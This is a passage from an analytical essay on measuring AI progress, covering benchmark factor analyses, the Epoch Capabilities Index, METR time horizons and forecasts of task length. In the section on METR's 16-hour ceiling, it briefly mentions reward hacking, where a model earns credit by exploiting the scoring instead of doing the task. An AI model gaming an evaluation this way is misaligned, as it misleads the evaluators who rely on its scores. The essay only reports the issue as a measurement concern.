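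Kearns also argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for model size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size, the two largest accounted for 41% and 36%. But this analysis also corrects for the S-shaped relationship between ability and test scores. When Kearns made that correction and left size out, the split was almost the same, with the three largest factors at 41%, 37% and 14%. The correction, rather than model size, therefore seems to have split the dominant factor. When Zhu tried a similar correction, the largest factor's share instead rose to 91.8%.

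According to Zhu, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 models, while Maimon and colleagues, who used a more permissive rule for keeping factors, found eight in 60 models. The number of factors depends partly on the rule and the tests, so it cannot be read as the number of abilities models have.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) directly compared possible factor structures, using individual answers from more than 4,000 models on the leaderboard that Kearns had used. A single general factor separated right from wrong answers in held-out data with a score of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding a specific factor for each benchmark raised the score to 0.95. Six unrelated factors without a general one did as well on that score but fitted the correlations between questions less well. The best description therefore includes both a general factor and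 specific ones.

Hardy and colleagues also note that many entries on the leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models. Thousands of such models provide much less independent evidence than thousands of unrelated models would. This is a problem for Kearns's results too.

### Whether models are becoming more specialised

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked at how the general component has changed over time. For 19 models with scores on five older benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, the first component explained 90% of the variance, or 77% after adjusting for date. After the adjustment, every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.71, and parallel analysis found no second component. As in Zhu's data, the benchmarks share more than a time trend.

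Krakauer then compared models from two shorter periods. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer interprets the drop as evidence that developers had begun to specialise, for example in reasoning or coding. If so, the measures would become worse proxies for one another.

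A narrower spread of ability would have the same effect as specialisation. With five benchmarks, shares of 92% and 77% correspond to average correlations of 0.90 and 0.71. If the variance in ability is nine times the variance in noise, benchmarks correlate at 0.90. Halving the spread of ability cuts its variance to a quarter, which lowers the correlation to 0.69 without any specialisation. The spread may well have narrowed, since the average score rose from 59% to 80%, leaving strong models less room to differ below the maximum score. Krakauer's data include only seven models in each period, too few to separate the two explanations.

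### One ability or many

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which a general dimension would appear. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer that raises it improves its model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers must work on each of them. Scores still rise together in that world because customers want models that can do many things and developers have the money to build them.

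AI history has examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks that nobody had specifically trained them to do.

Correlations between benchmarks cannot show whether one underlying capacity explains the scores. Krakauer compares the question with a dispute in psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed general intelligence to explain why people's scores on different tests correlate. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that such correlations arise easily if tests draw on overlapping sets of abilities. For example, if there were 100 unrelated abilities of equal importance and each benchmark drew on a random 80 of them, two benchmarks would share about 64. Their scores would then correlate at about 64/80, or 0.80, which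 is almost exactly the average Zhu found. One factor would dominate the results even though no general ability existed.

Adjusting for release date does not settle whether one capacity explains the scores, because a richer developer's models may lead others released in the same month on most benchmarks, even if the skills tested are unrelated. Zhu also acknowledges that strong positive correlations are equally consistent with one capability and with several that improve together.

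One shared ability and several separate abilities should produce different results when developers work on some skills more than others. If the ability is shared, training on contest mathematics should also improve desktop use, and even a skill that no developer works on should improve. If the abilities are separate, the neglected skill should not improve, and models from developers with different priorities should have different strengths.

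Epoch AI counts the Claude component as slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, since developers would have less reason to buy it if improving one skill improved all the others. But they might buy it even if training transferred well between skills. The uneven gains from reasoning training suggest that training transfers broadly but incompletely between skills.

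### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Epoch AI proposes testing models on unusual tasks that they could not have seen in training, and checking whether the results correlate with the general component. A strong correlation would support the idea of one underlying ability, because no developer could have worked on that skill separately. But it is hard to know which tasks are unusual when developers keep their training data secret. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, so a search for unusual tests could easily pick out those that seem to contradict a general ability.

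Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) come close to this test in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. Their factor analysis of 156 models on 10 benchmarks found one general factor. They then adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: completing a pattern of shapes, searching boxes for hidden tokens without looking twice in the same place, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The models' results on these tests correlated positively with general benchmark scores but also reflected something distinct from those scores.

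Part of the difference came from vision. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on a version of the box search that used only images, and 0.99 when text accompanied them. A model can therefore have the reasoning ability a task needs and still fail because it cannot read the images. The study tested only ten models, and their developers may have trained them on similar puzzles, so the correlation does not show that a general ability carried over to new tasks.

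A training experiment would provide more direct evidence. Researchers could train three copies of one model with the same computing power, the first on contest mathematics, the second on desktop tasks and the third on ordinary text for comparison. They would then test all three on mathematics, desktop tasks and several other skills that none had practised. Because the copies start out identical, differences in budget, staff or release date could not explain the results.

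Suppose desktop training raises the desktop score by 20 points more than training on ordinary text does. If mathematics training raises the desktop score by 18 points more than ordinary text does, the two skills share most of what training improves. If the difference is only 1 point, the skills are largely separate, however strongly their scores correlate across published models. The result would probably fall in between and vary by pair of skills, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment for each pair that a forecaster wants to treat as interchangeable.

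## Whether other measures predict task length and change pace with it

A forecaster can use one measure as a proxy for another without knowing why they agree, as long as the proxy predicts well. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, is a good candidate for predicting task length. It also goes back far enough to show whether benchmark scores and task length began growing faster at the same time.

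### Building the index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Liu and colleagues used the same formula for single tasks. Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks and infer difficulty entirely from the models' scores, without using human completion times.

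This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. Model X takes only the easier benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is 0. Model Y takes both. It scores 73% on the easier benchmark, so its capability is 1, and 27% on the harder one, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2. Model Z takes only the harder benchmark and scores 73%, so its capability is 3, three units above X's.

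Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores don't determine the scale's zero point, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes none of the predictions. They don't determine the size of a unit either, so the researchers fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models are at 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale, so one original unit equals about 24 index points.

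The formula gives each model a single capability score, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks, which probably favours mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would double its weight.

Epoch AI also publishes indexes for individual fields, such as mathematics and software engineering, but scales each to the level of the general index. The indexes can therefore show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for its general ability, but not that models as a group are further ahead in mathematics than in software.

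### Converting capability into minutes

To connect capability with task length, Ho and colleagues used the models that METR had tested. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of these models, chosen at random, and checked it on the rest. The line gives

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, the exponent is 5.20 and the predicted horizon is 181 minutes. For o3, with a capability of 2.51, the exponent is 4.68 and the predicted horizon is 108 minutes. The table compares the formula's predictions with METR's values on its older task suite, as Epoch AI lists them.

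| Model | Capability | Predicted horizon | METR's value | Predicted / METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 8.2 minutes | 19 minutes | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 86 minutes | 0.50 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 39 minutes | 1.18 |
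| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 91 minutes | 1.18 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 110 minutes | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes | 1.32 |

Ho and colleagues report an R² of 0.85. This statistic compares the squared errors of the predictions with those from guessing the average every time:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the logarithm of a measured horizon, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average of y. R² is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always predicting the average. Because horizons differ so much between old and new models, R² can be high even when individual predictions are wrong by a factor of two.

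The errors differ by developer. Five Claude models appear in both sources, and the formula underestimates all five, by 24% to 56%. It overestimates OpenAI's four reasoning models by 18% to 32%. Part of the overestimate may come from settings, since Ho and colleagues used those models at high reasoning effort and METR's values are for medium. But the pattern also fits the evidence that Claude models are unusually good at agentic coding for their general ability, which a single capability score can't measure.

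METR's revision changed the values by more than the formula's error for GPT-5. On the larger January 2026 suite, GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes and o3's is 121 minutes, so the same predictions, which had been too high, are now 15% and 11% too low.

Most single benchmarks predict task length less well than the combined capability does. Ho and colleagues could test only 18 of the 38 benchmarks, because the others shared fewer than five models with METR's data. The median R² of those 18 was 0.62. GPQA Diamond's was 0.75 and FrontierMath's was 0.97, but the FrontierMath result rests on only about ten models, and a line can fit so few points well by chance.

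SWE-bench Verified was among the worst predictors of METR's time horizons, which is surprising because its tasks resemble METR's more than the other benchmarks' tasks do. Its R² was negative, which means it predicted horizons worse than guessing the average would have. Flawed tests and differences in harness between the published scores may explain some of this. So few models were left for checking that one or two bad predictions could also be enough to make R² negative.

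Ho and colleagues give two doubling times for the horizon, about five months in the main text and four in a footnote. The footnote is right. The capability of record-setting models rose by 0.55 units a year, which the footnote uses to calculate that the horizon grew by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, a year. That is 2.9 doublings a year, or one every 4.1 months. A five-month doubling time corresponds to capability growth of 0.45 units a year, the slow end of the 95% interval.

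### Estimates checked against measurements

In December 2025, Epoch AI used the index to estimate the time horizons of three new models. Mordi, on the website Aigazine, reports the estimates as 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The fit between the index and METR's results had an R² of 0.92.

METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4.8 hours on the older suite and 5.3 on the larger one, about twice the estimate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours were twice as long as the result for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which implies about 6 hours for GPT-5.2. METR had already tested Gemini 3 Pro by then, so the index had put the wrong model first.

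The change of task suite explains most of the error for GPT-5.2. GPT-5's horizon was 1.56 times as long on the larger suite, and the same adjustment would raise the estimate for GPT-5.2 from 3.5 to 5.5 hours. The change does not explain the error for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was estimated at 2.6 hours but measured at 4.8 hours on the older suite. However, METR's interval for that measurement runs from 1.8 to 20.4 hours, so the estimate could still be right.

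According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon when the index came out. The formula from Ho and colleagues gives about 4.5 points per doubling. As a further check, the table applies the five-point rule to Epoch AI's scores of September 2026, starting from GPT-5's score of 150 points and horizon of 214 minutes.

| Model | ECI | Horizon from the five-point rule | METR's value |
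|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 1.1 hours | 1.0 hour |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 3.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 5.6 hours | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 7.1 hours | about 12 hours |

The rule works well for GPT-5.2 and again underestimates the two Opus models, though not Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For Claude Opus 4.6, it predicts 7.1 hours instead of 12, which is too low by about three quarters of a doubling. If horizons double every four months, this is an error of about three months in when models reach a given task length. That is acceptable for a forecast several years ahead but too large for comparing two current models.

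Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which includes results from internal benchmarks, but publishes the values only as a chart. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI read the values off the chart and fitted a line relating them to METR's time horizons.

| Model | Estimated 50% horizon | Estimated 80% horizon |
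|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |

The fit for the 50% horizon has an R² above 0.99, but both quantities rise with release date, so they would correlate strongly even if the newest models' values were noticeably wrong.

METR later estimated the horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", which is compatible with both 20 and 40 hours. As of August 2026, METR's tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a measured horizon. The post predicted that METR would not be able to confirm the longer estimates, because the longest task in its suite takes 30 hours and very few take more than 16. The 80% horizons are a better test of the method because they should be within the range METR can measure.

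### Why METR's measurements stop at 16 hours

The best models METR has tested fail few of its tasks. Its January 2026 suite contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If all of them took exactly eight hours and the slope were 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon (two working days) would complete about 65% of them, or 20 tasks. A model with a 40-hour horizon (a full working week) would complete about 80%, or 25 tasks, a difference of five.

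Decisions about individual runs can therefore change the estimated horizon substantially. METR checks for reward hacking, in which a model gets credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore suspicious runs. If they disallowed the successes on three of the 25 tasks, the estimate would drop from about 42 hours to 22.

The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because METR measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the others. If those estimates are too long, the horizons of recent models will be too long as well, and recent growth will look faster than it was.

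In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's point on METR's chart was well above the earlier trend line, but the uncertainty interval was so wide that, as Lee concludes, the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR stressed on Twitter that the measurement was extremely noisy.

### The change of pace in 2024

There is better evidence of an acceleration in 2024. Kwa and colleagues had suspected that time horizons started to double faster that year, although *METR Time Horizons* notes that the estimate depended on only six data points.

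Epoch AI looked for such a change in the ECI by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines meet, and 8 April 2024 fit best. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises each extra parameter. Lower values are better. The straight line had an AIC of 48.8 and the bent line 43.6, which gives an evidence ratio of exp((48.8 − 43.6)/2), or 13.5, in favour of the bend. The size and date of the change are less certain. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

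| Measure | Date of the break | Growth before | Growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' capability scale | April 2024 | 0.35 units a year | 0.69 units a year | 1.95 times |
| ECI | April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 times |
| METR's 50% horizon, in Epoch AI's analysis | October 2024 | not stated | not stated | 1.4 times |

The first two rows are hardly independent, because the ECI uses the method of Ho and colleagues and much of the same data. At five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, the two ECI rates imply a doubling every 7.2 months before the break and every 3.9 months after it, close to Kwa and colleagues' estimates of about seven and four months. But Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up when it fitted METR's data itself, so the size of the change depends on the method.

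Ho and colleagues also tested how often such a search finds an acceleration that never happened. They simulated histories in which capability rose at a constant rate and searched each one for a date after which growth at least doubled. On average, they found such a date in 38% of the histories, and in up to 54% when the data were noisy. The speed-up in the real data was 1.95 times, just below their threshold. A break in a single series is therefore weak evidence of a real acceleration. Breaks in two series would be better evidence, but less so here because the ECI and METR's chart largely track the same models.

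### Reasoning models as the cause

The usual explanation for the acceleration is the arrival of reasoning models. April 2024 seems too early for this, since OpenAI did not release o1-preview and o1-mini until September, but the early date could come from the method. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to the record-setting models of each type and found growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models was already at 137.3 points, compared with 132.6 for the other models.

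Reasoning models thus brought a jump of almost five points, or about one doubling of the horizon, and faster growth afterwards. A fit that forces two lines to meet cannot show a jump. The line for reasoning models, extended backwards, crosses the line for other models in early February 2024, so a joined fit should bend somewhere in the spring even if nothing changed until September. The October 2024 break that Epoch AI found in METR's data is also close to the release of the first reasoning models.

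Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a broader test on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a straight line, and the fastest-growing was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

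They judged each curve by how well it predicted data it had not been fitted to. For METR's horizon, they first fitted each curve to the models released up to January 2024 and compared its predictions with later results. They then repeated this through the rest of the series, adding the next model to the fitted data each time. Their main criterion, chosen in advance, was the average error over the following six months.

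For the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. The main conclusions stayed the same across four ways of preparing the data, such as including all major releases instead of only the record-setting ones. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test does not establish an exact growth rate.

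The test is limited evidence of a general acceleration. Epoch AI chose to divide models into two kinds after reasoning models had proved important, so a forecaster in early 2024 could not have known to use that division. The mathematics index and the ECI also share some benchmarks, including FrontierMath. All three measures draw mainly on mathematics and programming, the fields where reasoning training seems to have helped most.

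### The measure that did not speed up

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests that the test conditions may be the reason. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* expresses results from the WeirdML benchmark as human task times, so they can be compared with results from METR's older suite. The doubling times below come from the first and last model in each period.

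| Period | METR's tasks | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 8.4 months | 5.3 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to November 2025 | 4.3 months | 4.8 months |

Task length grew at similar rates on WeirdML and METR's tasks after June 2024. The two measures differ mainly in the earlier period, when task length was already growing faster on WeirdML. Comparing only recent rates would therefore hide the difference in how their pace changed.

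The earlier WeirdML doubling time is very uncertain. GPT-4's horizon of 24 minutes has an interval from 4 to 51 minutes, so the doubling time could be from 2.5 to 10 months. Epoch AI also notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. Progress on the benchmark may have accelerated too, but there are too few early results to show it.

The levels also differ. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 38 hours on WeirdML and about 12 on METR's tasks.

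### Whether the shared bend is an artefact

Lewis doubts that the ECI and METR's time horizon corroborate each other. Researchers build benchmarks around the models of the day, so both measures may share a flaw that could produce the same acceleration in each. For example, if both contain a growing share of problems with checkable answers, on which reasoning training works best, both would accelerate in 2024 even if progress on other work continued at its old pace.

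Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. A model that starts to score on such a benchmark may then get too much credit, which would also stretch the top of the scale and make recent progress look faster.

Lewis's objection that no capability scale has equal units also applies to claims that progress has accelerated. If capability rose in proportion to task length in hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) would be larger than all earlier progress combined. On METR's logarithmic scale, the same step is little more than one doubling.

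There are two reasons to think the bend is more than an artefact. First, METR gives old and new models largely the same tasks, so the bend in its results cannot come simply from switching from an easier test to a harder one partway through. The choice of tasks still matters, since METR's larger suite gave a shorter doubling time than the older one. Second, in Epoch AI's earlier comparisons, reasoning models did far better than their predecessors on the same mathematics problems, which faulty scales cannot explain.

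The WeirdML result is also evidence against a fault common to all benchmarks, because such a fault should have made progress appear to accelerate there too. The result is consistent with a real acceleration that was strongest where developers concentrated their training. If that is what happened, Lewis is right that the agreement between the two measures is weak evidence about work outside mathematics and programming.

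### Agreement in late 2026

Since September 2024, the highest ECI score has risen in a nearly straight line. Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year, using data up to 1 September 2026. Under the five-point rule, which equates five ECI points with one doubling of the horizon, that rate implies a doubling every 4.3 months. For task length, Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months after METR's November update. The two rates would match if one doubling took 4.2 points instead of 5.

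The predicted and reported horizons are also fairly close. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 165.3 points in early September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out. That is 15.3 points above GPT-5, or about three doublings, which gives a horizon of 30 hours. Faisal reports a work week, or 40 hours. The agreement is encouraging for a rule that dates from 2025, though Faisal's figure is third-hand.

Newsroom America reports that METR's update, by Kinniment and colleagues, adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. This should help with the 16-hour ceiling. But it also complicates the comparison with other measures, because some of the growth between the old suite and the new one may come from the change of tasks, as with GPT-5's horizon in January.

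It is harder to say whether progress has sped up again since 2024. METR's estimate that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 suggests that it has. The public ECI is less clear. Its record rose by 12.2 points between GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of 18 points a year, compared with 13 a year between o1-mini and GPT-5 Pro. But no model set a new record after that before the data end on 1 September, and the rate over the whole period from October is only 13.5. Because less than three months without a record is enough to remove the apparent acceleration, one strong release in September could bring it back.

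The ECI and task length agree least well with results on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest ECI scores. A single round of tests can't show how fast models are improving at this work. Naam looked at growth on research tasks inside AI companies and concluded that it is much slower than the ECI would suggest.

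These findings are consistent with the close match between the ECI and METR's horizon. Both are based mostly on self-contained tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on other people and other tasks, and that their goals may change partway through. An index can therefore predict performance on METR's tasks well even if models improve at workplace tasks at a different rate.

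## How the choice of one measure changes a forecast

If models improve at different rates at different kinds of work, two forecasters who follow different measures will predict different dates. Choosing a measure, data window, success threshold, harness or task set because of the answer it gives is cherry-picking, but a forecaster can make the same choice in good faith.

For example, two forecasters could both fit METR's results from 2024 onwards and get a doubling time of 89 days. One might start in 2024 because reasoning models changed how developers train models, while the other might try several starting years and keep the one with the fastest growth. Their charts would be identical, but if growth since 2024 had been slow, the first would still have published the result and the second would have picked another year.

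| Choice | One result | Another result |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | SWE-bench Verified: doubling in 70 days | Reasoning without written steps: 373 days |
| Data window | METR's larger suite since 2024: 89 days | Same suite since 2019: 196 days |
| Success threshold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 50%: 59 minutes | At 80%: 15 minutes |
| Harness | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter: 98.6% | Standard harness: 62.7% |
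| Task set | GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4: 97.6% | On FrontierMath Erdős: 3% |

With two options for each of the five choices, a forecaster can produce 32 different forecasts from published data.

People can honestly prefer measures that fit their view of AI. Hanania admits in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who see AI as a normal technology, himself included, prefer market indicators, while those who expect it to transform the world listen to people in the industry. Developers also have a commercial motive for choosing certain measures. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes the graphs OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra as "somewhat selected". The first graph shows the cost of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting. On Artificial Analysis's index, Fable 5.2 leads at that setting but only ties with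 its rivals one setting lower.

### One forecast at five rates

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when models will succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings (log₂(167/12)), so the wait from early February is 3.8 times the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Wait | Date reached |
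|---|---|---|---|
| 70 days | SWE-bench Verified | 266 days | late October 2026 |
| 89 days | METR's larger suite, models since 2024 | 338 days | January 2027 |
| 131 days | METR's larger suite, models since 2023 | 498 days | June 2027 |
| 207 days | METR's original suite, 2019 to early 2025 | 787 days | April 2028 |
| 373 days | Reasoning without written steps | 1,417 days | December 2029 |

The first and last rates come from other tasks and are included only to show how much the forecast date depends on the rate chosen. Neither suits this forecast. The 70-day figure is probably due to inaccurate time labels, and the other rate is for models that don't write out their reasoning, as a model working on a month-long project would. Even without these two rates, METR's own three give dates 15 months apart.

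The first date has already passed. For early September, when GPT-6 Astra came out, the five rates predict horizons of about 96, 62, 37, 24 and 18 hours. The 40-hour work week that Faisal reports is closest to the 37 hours predicted by the 131-day rate. But that report is third-hand, and the starting point is too uncertain for one later value to show which rate is right.

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 131 days per doubling, AI would reach a horizon of one working month in November 2027 if the true figure is 5.3 hours, and in July 2026 if it is 66 hours. The forecast moves by 16 months with no change in the rate. Uncertainty about the 12-hour estimate therefore matters about as much as uncertainty about the doubling time.

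The forecast date also depends on the success threshold. If the work requires an 80% success rate, the horizon is four to six times shorter, which adds 2 to 2.6 doublings. With a doubling every 131 days, the date moves from June 2027 to between March and May 2028.

All of these dates assume steady exponential growth. METR found that an exponential fitted its results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and without a slowdown in the data, small differences would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a sound reason not to fit such a curve, but it doesn't show that growth will continue for another four doublings.

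### Errors in both directions

A benchmark on which AI does well can make progress look general. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, repeats the researcher Tamay Besiroglu's example of measuring time horizons in chess. By that measure, AI systems in the early 1990s would have seemed capable of tasks lasting hours or days, and today's would seem capable of tasks lasting decades. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, but some researchers did regard chess as a good proxy for general intelligence. More recently, Second Thoughts points out, language models had passed human performance on a reading comprehension benchmark by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks.

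Computer use lagged behind other measures in 2025. Ho notes that people scored about 73% on OSWorld's two-minute tasks, while the best system scored a little over 40%. Anyone who looked only at OSWorld would have doubted that models could do hour-long tasks of any kind. Ho expected scores above 85%, close to saturation, by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version in mid-2026, so the forecast was too optimistic by at least half a year.

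Reactions to GPT-5 show how a measure can make progress look stalled. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that the model's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20. One reader replied that this was strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress whose curve reached four hours at the end of 2025. Another pointed out that the best SWE-bench score was 75%, while the scenario projected 85% by the end of that month.

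The first reader was narrowly right about 2025. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of four hours in early 2026, a few months behind the scenario's curve. Some of the rise to four hours comes from METR changing its task suite. The second comparison was weaker than it seemed. OpenAI's audit implies that the highest fair score on SWE-bench Verified is about 83.6%, so a forecast of 85% could fail however good the models were.

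When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, people reacted in the opposite way, with alarm. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was close to trend on the ECI, a broader measure. But the ECI's trend of 14 points a year corresponds to task length doubling about every four months, so even a model exactly on trend represents very fast growth.

### Two readings of the same company's data

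In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how often coding agents complete the company's research tasks without help. OpenAI presented the results as rapid progress, but Naam used the same data to argue that AI is improving much more slowly than forecasts imply.

The success rates for two ranges of task length are enough to show why. We can represent each range by its geometric midpoint, 2.8 hours for one and 5.7 hours for the other, and draw METR's logistic curve through the two points for each month.

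| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Agents became much better at long tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length and moved the 80% point further below the 50% point. A forecaster could therefore accurately describe progress as fast or slow, depending on which horizon they used.

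The 80% figures are uncertain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than the two-hour tasks that determine it. Naam's estimate for OpenAI is also 16 minutes, but he raised the reported success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, so the match is partly luck. Researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress at both thresholds.

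Which threshold to use depends on what happens when the agent fails. If a researcher can spot a bad result in a minute and try again, a 50% chance of success on a three-hour task is valuable. If checking takes as long as doing the work, even the 80% horizon may overstate how useful the agent is. Success rates also vary by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run its models.

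### Critics of METR's curve

Much of the criticism of METR's chart concerns whether its tasks represent real work. Witkin cites differences between the tasks and real work that METR's researchers listed themselves. A program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes have severe consequences in only a few. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

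METR accepts most of the premises. It says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. But it argues that other domains show similar exponential trends at different levels. The main disagreement is therefore about whether the gap between clean tasks and real work stays constant.

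In the comments on Ho's essay, Thomas Kwa of METR agreed that horizons vary greatly between domains and said that growth rates vary significantly too. But he expected benchmarks closer to economic value to be harder by a constant factor and to improve at similar rates. OpenAI's data provide an early test of this prediction, with mixed results. The doubling time at the 50% threshold is 5 months, close to METR's trend, but at the 80% threshold it is 19 months, which is much slower.

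Naam thinks the gap is growing. He calculates that estimates based on the ECI are 33 times the 80% horizon on real tasks for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. He puts Google's horizon on those tasks at nine minutes. METR's finding that people who know a codebase can work around ten times faster than newcomers would explain some of the gap, but not all of it.

Witkin's other main complaint is that METR timed a small sample of people drawn largely from its researchers' peers. ErnestScribbler partly answers this by finding that doubling times barely changed after adjustments to the human data. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals for horizons by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, notes that one of METR's researchers has also defended the central findings against methodological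 critics.

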